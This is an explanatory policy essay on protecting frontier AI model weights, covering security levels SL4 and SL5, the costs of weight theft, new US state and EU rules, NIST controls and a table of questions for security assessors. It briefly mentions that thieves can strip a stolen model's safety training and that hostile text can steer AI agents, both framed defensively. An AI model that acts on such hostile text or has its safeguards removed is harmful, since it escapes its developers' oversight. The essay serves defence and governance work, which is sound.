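*Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the most dangerous models are often never seen by the public. A company may test versions without safeguards, train versions to misbehave for research, and give some versions access to the systems that train other models. The essay proposes that any internal model riskier than the company's best public one should have protection against leading state-backed groups (OC4). The stricter security would cover a few models, not the whole company. The company would first need a complete list of its models.

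The argument for making this compulsory is that a developer bears only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose SL4 costs $200 million a year more than SL3 and cuts the yearly chance of losing the weights from 10 to 4 per cent. The extra spending is worthwhile if a theft would cost more than about $3.3 billion. A developer that counted only the estimated $78 million cost of training a model like GPT-4 would not pay for SL4. If criminals used the stolen model to attack hospitals and banks, the total damage could easily justify SL4, but most of the losses would fall on other people.

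Thiergart argues for going further, to SL5, partly because a thief can remove a stolen model's safety training. She also thinks sabotage would remain a danger even if China had models as good as America's. Once AI does much of the research on new AI, a developer that loses a few weeks to a rival's tampering might never catch up. This argument is speculative, but it answers the objection that guarding a model is pointless when others have one just as good.

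The same talk lists several obstacles: US security clearances take too long for the industry, many technical staff are not US citizens, few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert, and strict compartmentalisation would slow research. RAND, after studying seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, warns that overly strict rules could limit innovation, keep out small firms and harm US competitiveness. Applying the rules only to firms above a revenue threshold would protect small firms, but it wouldn't help large firms keep pace with foreign rivals.

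Developers already use some SL4 measures, but in 2025 Thiergart still listed as an open question whether a company could serve a model at SL5 at all. RAND's untested design of August 2026 suggests that a company could do so for restricted uses. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, forecasts that without a special effort, SL5 will arrive only after AI can automate much of AI research.

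A rule that demanded SL5 today would therefore either stop work on the models it covered or reward companies for claiming a level nobody can test. Requiring SL4 for the few most dangerous models is easier to justify. For SL5, governments could start with incentives. Thiergart suggests cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for developers that reach a high security level.

### What the law demands as evidence

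| Rule | Date | Evidence it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Proof of adequate cybersecurity, which regulators can ask to see |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 | A published framework, incident reports and a yearly independent audit |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | California's in force; New York's from 1 January 2027 | Published frameworks and incident reports, but no compulsory audit |
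| NIST's security controls | Voluntary for private companies | Documents, interviews and tests for each control |

The EU's code of practice covers general-purpose models, and its security chapter applies to those that could cause large-scale harm. Signing it is optional, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says a company may show compliance with the AI Act in other ways. According to ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, the code requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity" for models and the buildings that house them throughout a model's life, and it also covers insiders.

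"Adequate" is open to argument, but the code's text (European Commission, 2025) narrows it. Signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art measures and should keep assessing whether their measures work. A signatory that can show only a policy from last year would be in a weak position. Since August, regulators have been able to request information, gain access to a model or order its recall.

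Illinois requires more proof than the other states under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which became law in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that a developer must publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfer. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any important change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

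The audit duty applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). It begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, according to Wilson Sonsini. The auditor must be independent and experienced and must have access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026). The developer publishes a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or to the authorities within 24 hours if lives are at risk, according to Carahsoft, a supplier of technology to governments.

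Cooley (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. This is only partly true, because the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer that promised little could pass, while one that promised SL4 and fell slightly short could fail despite being much better protected. Readers of an audit report should therefore read the framework first. The fines are also small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation, which is 0.2 per cent of $500 million, and $3 million for later ones.

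Illinois otherwise follows the California and New York laws closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Compulsory audits may spread, as Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification organisations and a draft federal bill would license them. Illinois could accept compliance with future federal rules instead of its own if they are at least as strict, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

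Under the Illinois law, developers choose and pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a separate proposal, suggests that with only about five leading developers, a government assessor could be faster and more independent. The government would need enough skilled staff, though. Under that proposal, a developer could release its model if the assessor missed the deadline.

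NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, was not written for AI. In August 2025 the agency proposed overlays, which select and adapt those controls for uses such as AI agents and model development. Its assessment guide, SP 800-53A, gives three ways to check a control: examine the records, interview the staff and test the mechanism. An assessor can use these methods regardless of what the law requires. To check a rule that two people must approve access to a model's weights, the assessor would read the approval log, ask an engineer how the rule works at night, and watch someone try to access the weights alone.

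### Ten questions for an assessor

A company's answers are more reliable if the assessor chooses which accounts, machines and dates to inspect, and watches staff collect the evidence from live systems. A company may reasonably refuse to hand over a list of its weaknesses, but it can show the assessor the list on its premises.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
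| What are you protecting, and from whom? | A dated inventory that names an attacker and a level for each asset, including the control plane and internal tools | One security level for the whole company |
| Who can read or copy the weights today? | A list from the live system that includes programs, suppliers and administrators | A number from memory |
| What happens if one person tries to open the weights alone? | A refused attempt in front of the assessor, and the alert it produced | A sentence from the policy |
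| How long would it take to send the weights out? | A trial with dummy data over every route, including backups | "We would notice" |
| Which credentials never expire? | A count of permanent keys, with the age, owner and permissions of each | An average lifetime for all credentials |
| What could hostile text make your AI agents do? | Each agent's permissions, and tests by attackers who adapted to the defences | "The model is trained to refuse" |
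| Which suppliers' software can reach internal data? | A list of connected applications, and a test that began inside one of them | A folder of suppliers' certificates |
| Who last tried to break in, and what did the rules forbid? | The full report with its goal, time limit and exclusions, and a second test after the repairs | A one-page letter with no serious findings |
| How fast can you cut off an intruder on a Sunday night? | Times from an unannounced drill, measured from the intruder's first action | The average time staff take to open an alert |
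| Which of your own security rules are you breaking now? | A list of exceptions, each with an owner, a reason and an end date | "None" |
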